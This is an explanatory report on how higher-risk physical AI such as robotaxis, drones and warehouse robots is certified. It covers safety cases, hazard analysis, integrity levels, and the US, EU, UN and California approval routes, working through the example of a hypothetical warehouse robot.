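# Certification, safety cases and safe states for higher-risk physical AI

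## Physical AI and the terms used to judge its safety

Physical AI is a common name for machines whose movements are decided at least partly by learned software. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, humanoid robots and some surgical robots. "Learned" means that engineers trained a model on recorded or simulated examples to turn camera images into motor commands, instead of writing the rule themselves. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of these machines and their predecessors into three generations: machines of the 1950s to 1970s that replayed fixed motions without sensing, machines that reacted to vision and touch through if-then rules, and, since the 2010s, machines that plan and learn from experience.

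Before such a machine works among people, someone has to show that it is safe enough, and often someone else has to judge whether they have. Certification is the formal last step, in which a competent body confirms that the machine meets stated rules. Much of the reasoning is set out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers developed most of these methods for machines whose behaviour was specified in writing, so they are difficult to apply to software that learns its behaviour from data.

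### What makes a use higher-risk

The demand for a long safety argument grows with the energy a machine carries, because energy limits how badly a mistake can hurt someone. Hardly anyone would ask for such an argument about a robot vacuum cleaner. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI, alleged that the company's humanoids could strike with more than double the force that fractures an adult skull. This is an allegation, not a court finding, but it concerns how badly the machine could hurt someone. Closeness to people matters as much. When a Unitree H1 humanoid lost control during testing in July 2025, it damaged equipment, but the same malfunction in a crowd could have injured people.

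A supervising human can catch many errors before they do harm, but higher-risk uses often have no supervisor. Yang and colleagues also describe a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The car should have stayed where it was, but its perception software misclassified the situation and its planning software began to pull over, which is normally the cautious thing to do.

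Physical AI can also cause harm that nobody can undo. Researchers can reset a software agent's test environment and run it again. Zhu and Cai (2026) observe in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that physical systems add sensing error, wear and consequences that cannot always be reset. Their review of evidence up to August 2026 finds that robotics experiments have shown feasibility within bounds, which is well short of reliable unattended work in the open world.

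### A robot in a warehouse aisle

A hypothetical warehouse robot makes the terms easier to follow. It weighs 300 kg, moves on wheels, and uses its one arm to pick goods from shelves in areas where people walk. A learned vision model locates the goods and people from camera images, and software uses the model's output to plan the robot's route and the arm's motion. At 1.2 metres per second, a slow walking pace, the robot has about 216 joules of kinetic energy, roughly the same as a 10 kg weight after falling 2.2 metres.

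Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works out the stopping distance of a mobile robot in just such an aisle:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

The first term is the distance the robot covers during the delay *t* between sensing and braking, the second is the braking distance at deceleration *a*, and *m* is a margin. With a speed *v* of 1.2 m/s, a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the total is 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. If a pallet blocks the view so that the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it is going too fast, regardless of its planner's confidence score. Doubling the speed to 2.4 m/s increases the required distance to 2.6 metres.

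### Hazard, risk and what remains

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the robot's moving arm, though most of the time it harms nobody. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, use the example of a pedestrian to show how a hazard can lead to harm. The possibility of a collision exists in all traffic. It becomes a hazardous event when a vehicle fails to slow down and a pedestrian is near, and harm follows if nobody, including the pedestrian, averts it.

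*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. According to Nolte and colleagues, the probability depends on how often the dangerous behaviour occurs, how much time the machine spends where it could hurt someone, and how often people fail to bring the event under control. Suppose the warehouse robot passes people 200 times a day and fails to slow down in one pass out of 100,000, and the person fails to step aside in one out of ten of those cases. That gives 0.0002 contacts a day, or one every 5,000 days. With fifty robots in the warehouse, there would be one every 100 days. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on the severity of the injuries, which could range from a bruise to a crushed chest.

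*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after protective measures. The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to first design out or minimise the hazard, then protect people against what is left, then tell users about any risk the protection does not cover. For the robot, residual risk includes hitting a person who steps out from behind a rack less than half a metre ahead, because no brake acts fast enough. Slowing the robot would reduce this risk, but eliminating it would mean never letting the robot move. Nolte and colleagues similarly argue that vehicle developers cannot foresee every situation in an open world, and that extreme caution sacrifices the mobility people want from a vehicle.

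Engineers therefore use *safety* in a relative sense, to mean freedom from unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an international standard on harm that road vehicles cause without any fault, defines risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in a given context. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, instead defines risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This comparison is easier to test, but it needs a human baseline, which the warehouse robot does not obviously have.

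In everyday language, "safe" tends to have the absolute sense of no danger at all, and legislators sometimes adopt that sense. Under one clause of Germany's rules for driverless vehicles, a permit is withdrawn when a danger to life and limb cannot be ruled out. Nolte and colleagues point out that this clause, read literally, would forbid all operation, while another clause of the same rules accepts the ordinary risk of local traffic.

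### Conditions of use, and two kinds of checking

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the warehouse robot, these might be dry, level floors, normal lighting, a top speed of 1.2 m/s, and no one present except trained adult staff. A school visit to the warehouse would take the robot outside its ODD, even though the robot itself has not changed. ISO also counts the machine's own condition as part of the ODD, including its speed and its computing and sensing capabilities.

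*Verification* checks that a system meets its written requirements. If the robot must stop within 0.95 metres from full speed, an engineer can run it at that speed and measure the stopping distance. *Validation* checks that the requirements and the finished system are safe and adequate in real use. Someone validating the robot would inspect the aisles where it will work. If stacked pallets leave only 0.8 metres of clear view at some corners, the robot is unsafe there even if it passes every braking test.

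### Harm with a fault and harm without one

*Functional safety* is protection against harm caused by faults in hardware or software. For example, if a wire to a robot's brake breaks, a second circuit detects the break and cuts the drive power. For cars, the reference is the ISO 26262 series of standards, which covers how to prevent and control such faults.

A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. For example, a robot may drive towards a crouching picker because its vision model does not recognise a person in a reflective rain cape. ISO distinguishes two sources of such weaknesses: gaps in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, and limits of the technology, such as a sensor whose range is too short. Either kind may have no effect until a particular circumstance, which ISO calls a triggering condition, sets it off.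 In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway.

ISO covers such weaknesses in a separate standard for a practical reason, although it acknowledges that they could be treated as design faults. The ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, so a search for faults will not find a function that was inadequate from the start. The remedies also differ. Better sensors, a narrower ODD or tests in more unusual conditions help against an insufficiency, whereas a second copy of the same vision model would probably miss the same crouching picker.

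### Why learned software strains older certification

Traditional assurance starts from a written requirement. Engineers build to it, and reviewers trace each part of the design back to it. With learned software, the requirement is hard to write. Specifying "stop for people", for example, would mean defining a person in terms of pixels, including every posture, garment and half-hidden leg, which no one can do. The developer instead collects labelled images, which stand in for the definition. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difficulty the specification bottleneck. Proofs need properties, tests need criteria and monitors need conditions to check, but the underlying requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations. The paper proposes a research agenda in which large general-purpose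 AI models would draft candidate requirements, and formal checks, evidence and human reviewers would sift them.

Reading the software does not fill the gap. A reviewer who finds an instruction to brake when the clear distance falls below 0.95 metres can see what it is for. A trained network consists of a very large number of numerical weights, with no stated purpose for any of them. Mathematical proof has a related problem. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), control engineers have traditionally framed safety as a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. For the robot, suppose *h* is the clear distance ahead minus the stopping distance. The robot is in the safe set while *h* is zero or more, and a controller that always brakes early enough to keep it there is provably safe. But the proof requires the true distance, and the robot has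 only the vision model's estimate. If the model misses a person, the robot's calculation of *h* leaves that person out. The workshop report calls for new forms of certification for systems that intertwine perception and control.

The hardest cases give no sign that anything is wrong. One is what Or calls "silent failure", in which a machine acts with high confidence on a false picture of the world. He traces an example through the warehouse, where an out-of-date map makes an aisle look clear. The planner chooses a shortcut through the aisle, a filter on instructions passes the order because fetching a pallet is harmless, and the wheel controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid. No component reports an error. Or has a commercial interest in the subject as head of the company STATE16, so his case for an extra layer that authorises each action deserves some caution. But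 ISO also lists incorrect perception among the causes of harm in fault-free systems, so the failure he describes does not depend on that argument.

Some of these problems predate machine learning. ISO 21448 also covers noisy sensors and hand-written rules of thumb, though ISO singles out machine learning as an area where these weaknesses matter. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) argues that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address what is peculiar to learned software. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) takes a more conservative approach that keeps the existing standards. It proposes leaving the learned component opaque and adding a monitor, verifiable under ISO 26262, that would detect the failure and bring the machine to safety. The approach is attractive because the monitor can be small and conventional, but someone still has to define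 what counts as a failure, so part of the specification problem remains.

Regulators have begun to rely less on fixed tests. New United Nations rules for driverless vehicles rest more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a March 2026 session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

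### Four roles and the order of work

The *developer* designs the machine and makes the case that it is safe. An *independent assessor*, with no stake in the product's release, judges the evidence. The *regulator* grants, limits or withdraws permission where the law requires it. The *operator* runs the machine day to day; the warehouse company is the operator of the picking robot. Legal texts divide these roles differently. The European Commission distinguishes manufacturers, technical services, approval authorities and transport service operators, while in the Machinery Regulation "operator" means the individuals who run, clean or repair the machine. The picker who walks down the aisle may hold none of the four roles. Zhu and Cai insist on distinguishing such people from those who delegate work to a machine or run it. They reason that these people bear the consequences without having agreed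 to them and need their own ways to complain and obtain a remedy.

The developer usually starts by finding out which approval the machine needs, then identifies the hazards and sets targets for how much risk may remain. In the safety case, the developer argues that the machine meets those targets, using test results as evidence, and the assessor looks for weaknesses in both the argument and the evidence. The design must also include a safe state, a condition of acceptably low risk that the machine can reach and hold. For a driverless vehicle, this is usually a stable stop. After release, monitors check the machine's behaviour during operation, and the developer and operator record and report incidents. The UN rules already require much of this from manufacturers, including credible simulations, continuous performance monitoring and an on-board data recorder, as UN News (2026) reports. After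 a software update or a move to a new site, the old evidence may no longer apply, in which case the regulator may restrict or suspend permission to operate. Earlier steps may also need to be revisited, because a single incident report can reveal a hazard that nobody had listed, and the safety case then has to change.

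## Finding the approval a machine needs

The approval a machine needs depends on its legal product category and where it will run. A developer who used the same vision model in a taxi, a drone and a warehouse robot would deal with a different authority for each. Four routes cover most cases, and they differ most in whether anyone outside the company must agree before the machine starts work.

| Route | Who decides | On what evidence | When |
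|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification (US federal vehicle rules) | The manufacturer | Its own tests and analysis against federal standards | Before sale; the regulator may investigate later |
| Type approval (UN and EU vehicle rules) | A public approval authority | Safety management, safety case, tests | Before sale, once for each vehicle type |
| Staged permit (California) | The state's motor vehicle department | Test miles and a safety case | Before each stage of operation |
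| Third-party conformity assessment (some EU machinery, most EU medical devices) | A notified body, meaning an assessment organisation that a government has designated | Technical file, plus a specimen or the maker's quality system | Before sale |

A machine may need more than one approval. To run paid robotaxis in San Francisco, a company needs a permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and vehicles that are legal under federal rules. It must also meet the requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission.

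### Self-certification: Zoox and the Cybercab

No US authority approves the safety of a car model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes performance requirements, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them. NHTSA describes its role as oversight, and investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to meet the standards. This process is fast and puts legal responsibility on the company that knows the design best.

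But the standards assume a human driver. They require brake pedals, mirrors and windscreen wipers, which make little sense in a car without manual controls. The maker of such a car can ask NHTSA for an exemption, or it can conclude that some requirements do not apply and certify the car anyway.

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox has tried both self-certification and exemption. It self-certified its vehicle in July 2022, according to Gear Live (2026), and in March 2023 NHTSA began to investigate the process and data behind the claim. Zoox eventually agreed to stop saying that its purpose-built vehicles met the standards, and sought exemptions instead. Its first exemption came from a programme that does not let companies charge for rides, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In September 2025 Zoox therefore applied under Part 555 of the federal rules for relief from parts of eight standards.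 A Part 555 exemption permits paid service with a limited number of vehicles for a limited time. NHTSA must generally find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as a compliant one. NHTSA approved the application in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

Tesla did not apply for an exemption for the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It certified that the vehicles met "all applicable" standards and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened the case, NHTSA says it will consider how far the certification rested on Tesla's own decisions that certain standards did not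 apply.

In September the agency ordered Tesla to justify the certification under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) put the sum at stake at $139 million. The answers were due by October 30, according to *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (EconoTimes, 2026). Tesla has since answered all 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its reply contains no information. Passengers in Austin therefore cannot learn from the public reply which standards Tesla tested the car against and which it set aside.

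Stan points out that self-certification is the normal mechanism, and that the dispute is over whether it covers a vehicle without controls that the standards specify. It would therefore be unfair to call this a loophole. NHTSA is also rewriting those standards. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) presents NHTSA and Tesla as sharing a goal but possibly disagreeing about the pace. Tesla may have correctly guessed how the rules will change, but the existing standards remain in force until NHTSA replaces them.

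Even if Tesla's certification proved flawless, a more serious weakness would remain, because the federal standards cover the vehicle's equipment and barely address how well its software drives. The proposed braking rule keeps the stopping-distance test, but NHTSA calls whether the car brakes at the right moment "an independent question relating to Automated Driving System (ADS) performance", in a passage that Covington quotes. On the day it announced that proposal, the agency withdrew AV STEP, a planned voluntary federal programme for automated vehicles.

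NHTSA can still treat bad driving as a safety defect once the cars are on the road. It opened one such file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), on 9 October after a petitioner sent in three videos of Tesla robotaxis. The file lists no crashes. It covers both the Cybercab and the Model Y, which has a steering wheel, so the alleged problem is unrelated to the Cybercab's missing controls.

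### Type approval: the same rules under two treaties

Under type approval, a public authority examines a vehicle design before sale, and the manufacturer then builds copies of the approved type. The main international rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva. On 24 June 2026 its members voted for the same rules on driverless vehicles twice, once under each of two treaties. The votes produced UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which have very different legal effects.

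No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. A vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. More than half of the agreement's 62 parties took part in the vote, which was unanimous, CTV News reports. At a drafting session in January, the Swiss representative asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. A country that accepts the vehicle therefore depends on the competence of an authority it does not control.

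GTR No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China, and which does not provide for mutual recognition. Nobody can obtain an approval under the GTR, which is closer to a template for national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), after a vote in favour, each party is expected to start the process of bringing all or part of the text into its own rules. A party that concludes it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing and gives the reason. For the United States this would mean a new rulemaking, which Covington calls "a lengthy and uncertain process". China's representative said in January that a national regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

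No. 185 is due to enter into force on 30 January 2027, and no authority can grant an approval under it before then. Parties have six months to object from the United Nations notification of 30 July 2026, and the regulation enters into force on the day it counts as adopted. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate in June, of about a month. Blocking the regulation would take objections from thirteen of the 62 parties, which is improbable after a unanimous vote. An individual country can still stay out by objecting, or by giving notice that it will not apply the regulation from the day it enters into force.

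The European Union has had a type approval for driverless vehicles since September 2022, when Regulation 2022/1426 entered into force. The European Commission limited it to three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. National approval authorities assess the system themselves or have designated test organisations, called technical services, do it. Member states keep the right to regulate driverless traffic and local transport services, so an approved robotaxi may still need local permission.

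Fully automated vehicles have also been limited in number, because their approvals have relied on a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year across the Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, prepared for the removal of that limit, but only for valet parking. It restricts speed to 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), in force since 22 June, then allowed cars with such systems to be approved in unlimited numbers. Robotaxis are still subject to the 1,500 limit. No. 185 might eventually help them, since EU law incorporates regulations under the 1958 agreement either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules (European Commission,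 2025).

Type approval is attractive because specialists examine the evidence before the public encounters the machine, and one examination can open many markets. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects common rules to spare developers the extra work caused by fragmented national approaches. The forum also adopted 92 amendments to make existing regulations fit driverless vehicles, including those without driver controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). NHTSA is adapting its own standards to driverless vehicles a few at a time.

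The UN regulations on automated driving systems took about five years to draft, and the technology moved on in the meantime. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). The UN working group already has a plan for further work from 2026 to 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

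### A permit in stages: California

California grants permission for driverless vehicles in stages. The current rules date from 28 April 2026, although some provisions take effect later. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each test phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. A driverless car therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before commercial service, and a driverless truck needs a million, of which 200,000 must be in California, according to Covington. Before these rules, the state did not allow driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds on its roads.

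Mileage alone would prove little about rare crashes, so the company must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas. The DMV evaluates its substance and may bring in outside technical help. Federal practice is much looser. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged manufacturers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but it neither approves nor comments on them, and most have described the product only in general terms.

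The main advantage of stages is that the company must justify each increase in public exposure with evidence from the previous stage. A serious flaw has a good chance of appearing while a safety driver is still on board. Stages also give the state an option between full permission and none, because it can hold a company at driverless testing until the evidence improves.

A company in California could complete every required mile and document and still not know whether the DMV will grant a deployment permit. The DMV must first find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the regulations do not define. EU law at least ties the phrase to a comparison with manual driving.

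The rules may also be short-lived. Covington reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have vowed legal action and that some state and federal politicians want to overturn the rules. Some of the design requirements, such as a visual indicator that the automated system is engaged, may conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design. A California permit is also not valid in other states, so it does not cover operation in Austin.

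### Third-party assessment: machinery, medical devices and drones

None of these vehicle rules apply to a robot that stays inside a warehouse, which the EU regulates as machinery. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. For most products, the manufacturer will still check its own design, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which in practice is close to American self-certification.

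Part A of the Regulation's first annex lists the exceptions, which require a notified body. Most are machines with familiar mechanical hazards, such as vehicle lifts. The two new ones are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the notified body has to assess only the built-in system. The manufacturer can have the body examine a specimen of the design, verify each unit, or approve and supervise the manufacturer's full quality system.

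Whether the list covers learned software depends on what the software is for. A simple model that decides when to stop for a person performs a safety function, while a far more sophisticated one that chooses which box to pick does not. The term "self-evolving" is harder to apply because the Regulation does not define it. The term plainly covers a system that keeps learning at the customer's site. It is debatable whether it also covers a model that the developer trained once and then froze, and many learned safety functions are likely to use such models.

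The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for providers of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under certain listed laws and the product needs third-party assessment under those laws. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For road vehicles and aircraft, the Act leaves the requirements to sector legislation. The 2024 text applied the duties directly to machinery, but the overlap between the Act and machinery law was contested in the Omnibus negotiations, so a robot maker should work from the amended annex.

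Notified bodies have specialised knowledge that a small manufacturer may lack, and they assess the product before it can hurt anyone. However, the manufacturer chooses and pays the body. There is also little settled practice for assessing learned safety functions, so two competent bodies could reach different conclusions about the same robot.

In the EU, notified bodies already assess surgical robots and all other medical devices except those with the lowest risk. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, requires the evidence to include a clinical evaluation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, a public agency, makes the decision itself. Surgical robots have mostly reached the American market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. This saves time when a new model differs little from the old one, but the test is awkward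 to apply to learned software that takes over a movement the surgeon used to make. The agency has more demanding routes for novel or higher-risk devices, up to full premarket approval.

For drones, approval usually applies to the flight. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 sorts operations into three categories. In the "open" category, a drone under 25 kg may fly within the pilot's sight and up to 120 metres high without prior authorisation. A delivery drone that flies out of sight normally falls into the "specific" category, where the operator gives the national aviation authority a risk assessment of the planned operation that covers the people below and other aircraft nearby. The "certified" category, which includes carrying passengers, is closest to conventional aviation and requires certificates for both the aircraft and the operator. The same drone can change category when its operator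 plans a different route. This makes sense because a falling drone is far more dangerous over a crowd than over a field, but an operator with many different routes faces a lot of paperwork.

### The warehouse robot's route in the EU

The 300 kg picking robot is machinery, so units placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 fall under the old directive, and later units fall under the Regulation. This is decided for each machine separately, so if the supplier delivers the fifty robots in batches around that date, both laws may apply to the same fleet.

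For the later units, the developer needs to know what stops the robot when a person is near. This could be a laser scanner wired to a conventional safety controller that cuts the drive power whenever anything enters the zone ahead. If the learned vision model only finds goods and plans routes, no learned component performs a safety function, so Part A does not apply. The developer can then carry out the assessment itself and sign the declaration. The robot also does not meet the AI Act's high-risk test for products, because third-party assessment is not compulsory.

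Suppose the developer leaves out the scanner to save money and relies on the vision model to recognise people and trigger the stop. If the model goes on learning in the warehouse, a notified body must assess that system. If the developer freezes the model before sale, whether this assessment is required depends on how one reads "self-evolving". The developer would be sensible to get a notified body's written view before settling the design, because adding a scanner afterwards means new hardware and new tests. The AI Act's requirements could also apply to this version from August 2028, depending on how the amended Act treats machinery.

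The scanner is therefore the easier route to approval, and it can stop the robot without recognising the crouching picker in the rain cape as a person. But it covers only a flat zone near the floor, and the robot's arm swings at shoulder height, so the developer still has to address the risk from the arm before signing anything.

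## Identifying hazards and setting safety targets

Before declaring a machine safe, a developer needs to list the ways it could hurt someone and judge how unlikely each one has to be. Engineers start from the operational design domain (ODD), because the same motion can be harmless in one place and lethal in another. Makers of driverless vehicles in the EU draw up the ODD themselves, but Regulation 2022/1426 lists conditions that the vehicle must be able to recognise, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the type of road.

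The warehouse robot's ODD is simpler, but its 300 kg base could still crush someone against a rack, its arm could hit someone's head, its gripper could trap fingers, and goods could fall. The developer has to check every task for hazards, including charging and clearing jams. Clearing a jam puts a worker's hands inside the machine.

### Rating a hazard

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, rates each hazard on severity, exposure and avoidability. Being crushed against a rack is a serious injury. The robot passes people 200 times a day, or ten times an hour over a 20-hour day, which counts as frequent exposure because it is more than roughly once every fifteen minutes. An alert person can usually step aside from a robot moving at a slow walking pace, so the developer might rate the harm as avoidable. The standard's decision tree then gives performance level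 d, the second highest of five. If the developer decides that a person in a narrow aisle has no room to step aside, the required level rises to e, which is ten times as strict. An assessor should examine the reasoning behind the avoidability rating closely, because it can't be settled by measurement.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, uses the same three ingredients but calls the third controllability. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard defines controllability through "the timely reactions of the driver", but a driverless vehicle has no driver. A cautious analyst can assume the worst controllability class throughout. Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, instead propose rating how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a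 backup and reach a safe stop before a fault becomes dangerous. They would compare the backup the designers claim with the one available at that place and time, because a truck designed to pull onto the hard shoulder cannot do so where the shoulder is blocked. They also propose measuring how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate the vehicle's next move. ISO 26262 does not include these proposals.

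Each unacceptable hazard then requires at least one safety function. For the crushing hazard, the function could be to cut drive power when a person enters the zone ahead and stop the machine before contact. The rating determines how reliable the function must be.

### Hazards that arise when every part works

Analysts can use two older methods to identify hazards caused by failed parts, such as the broken brake wire. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list each component, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. In a fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

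System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each dangerous case could arise.

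A safety scanner often stores several protective zones, and the warehouse robot has to switch to a shorter one when it docks at a shelf, or the shelf itself would trigger a stop. If the route planner selects the zone, an out-of-date map could place the robot at a shelf when it is in an open aisle. The planner would then select the 0.3-metre docking zone while the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 metres to stop. The scanner, the brakes and the planner would all be working as designed, so an analysis of broken parts would probably miss the danger. An analyst using STPA would find it by asking when "select the short zone" is an unsafe command. The remedy is to have a safety-rated measurement of wheel speed select the zone instead of the planner.

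The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco fits the same scheme, because the command to pull over is usually sensible but was dangerous in that situation.

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, argue that failure analysis and fault trees are no longer enough for highly automated vehicles, and they see promise in STPA. But they note that analysts have mostly applied it to the machine and its human operators, leaving out managers and regulators, whose poor decisions can also cause accidents. An analysis that leaves out the map supplier, for example, will miss the hazard of an outdated map.

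### Integrity levels and their numbers

An integrity level specifies how reliably a safety function must work. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4), and ISO 13849 has five performance levels (PL a to e). Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone.

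| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | none |

PL d therefore means between one in ten million and one in a million dangerous failures per hour. The fifty warehouse robots together run 365,000 hours a year, so at PL d the fleet would have one dangerous failure every 2.7 to 27 years on average. These bands apply to functions in frequent or continuous use. For a function that acts less than once a year, IEC 61508 instead limits the chance that it fails when needed. For SIL 2, that chance is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

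ISO 26262 assigns hazards in cars an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the class numbers for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3) gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Losing all braking in city traffic scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it is ASIL D. The target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for B and C. ASIL A has no target.

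A level also includes requirements that aren't expressed as failure rates. Engineers must write, review and test software more rigorously at higher levels, and the level achieved under ISO 13849 depends partly on whether the hardware has a second channel and how well it detects its own faults.

### Why a neural network has no such number

The failure rates in the table describe hardware that wears out or breaks at random, which software does not do. If a trained network with fixed weights fails to detect the picker in the reflective rain cape, it will fail on the same image every time. Its failure rate is the rate at which it receives images it gets wrong, and that depends on the warehouse. If one picker in a thousand wears such a cape and the company then issues capes to everyone, the rate could rise a thousandfold even though the weights stay the same.

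For ordinary software, the standards require a disciplined development process in place of a failure rate. That process depends on traceable requirements, and a neural network's weights can't be traced to requirements.

Measuring the rate directly takes a very long time. If the vision model alone had to meet the upper limit of PL d, at ten passes an hour it could miss no more than one person in ten million passes. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million passes without a dangerous miss. The fleet makes 10,000 passes a day, so the trial would last more than eight years, and the result would not automatically carry over to a retrained model. Burton and McDermid similarly object to using failure rates as the only measure of automated driving. They argue that the rates are hard to demonstrate with confidence, that conditions vary too much to extrapolate from tests, and that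 past data predict the future poorly when both the system and its surroundings change.

Adding a second network helps less than it would if the two networks' errors were independent. With independent errors, two networks that each miss one person in a thousand would both miss the same person once in a million passes. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as similar training images, both would miss the same person about once in ten thousand passes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety research, also warns that redundant components may share software, calibration or power supplies. Melchior has proposed a certification framework that would require makers to report how much their safety channels have in common.

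Some suppliers sell computer chips with an ASIL rating, and a developer may run a neural network on one. The rating means that the chip will do the network's arithmetic reliably, but the network can still produce a wrong answer.

### What the newer standards add

ISO 21448 covers harm that a system can cause without having a fault. It requires developers to search for conditions that trigger such harm, such as low sun that blinds a camera, and to argue that any undiscovered conditions are rare enough. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "rare enough", and they expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex system.

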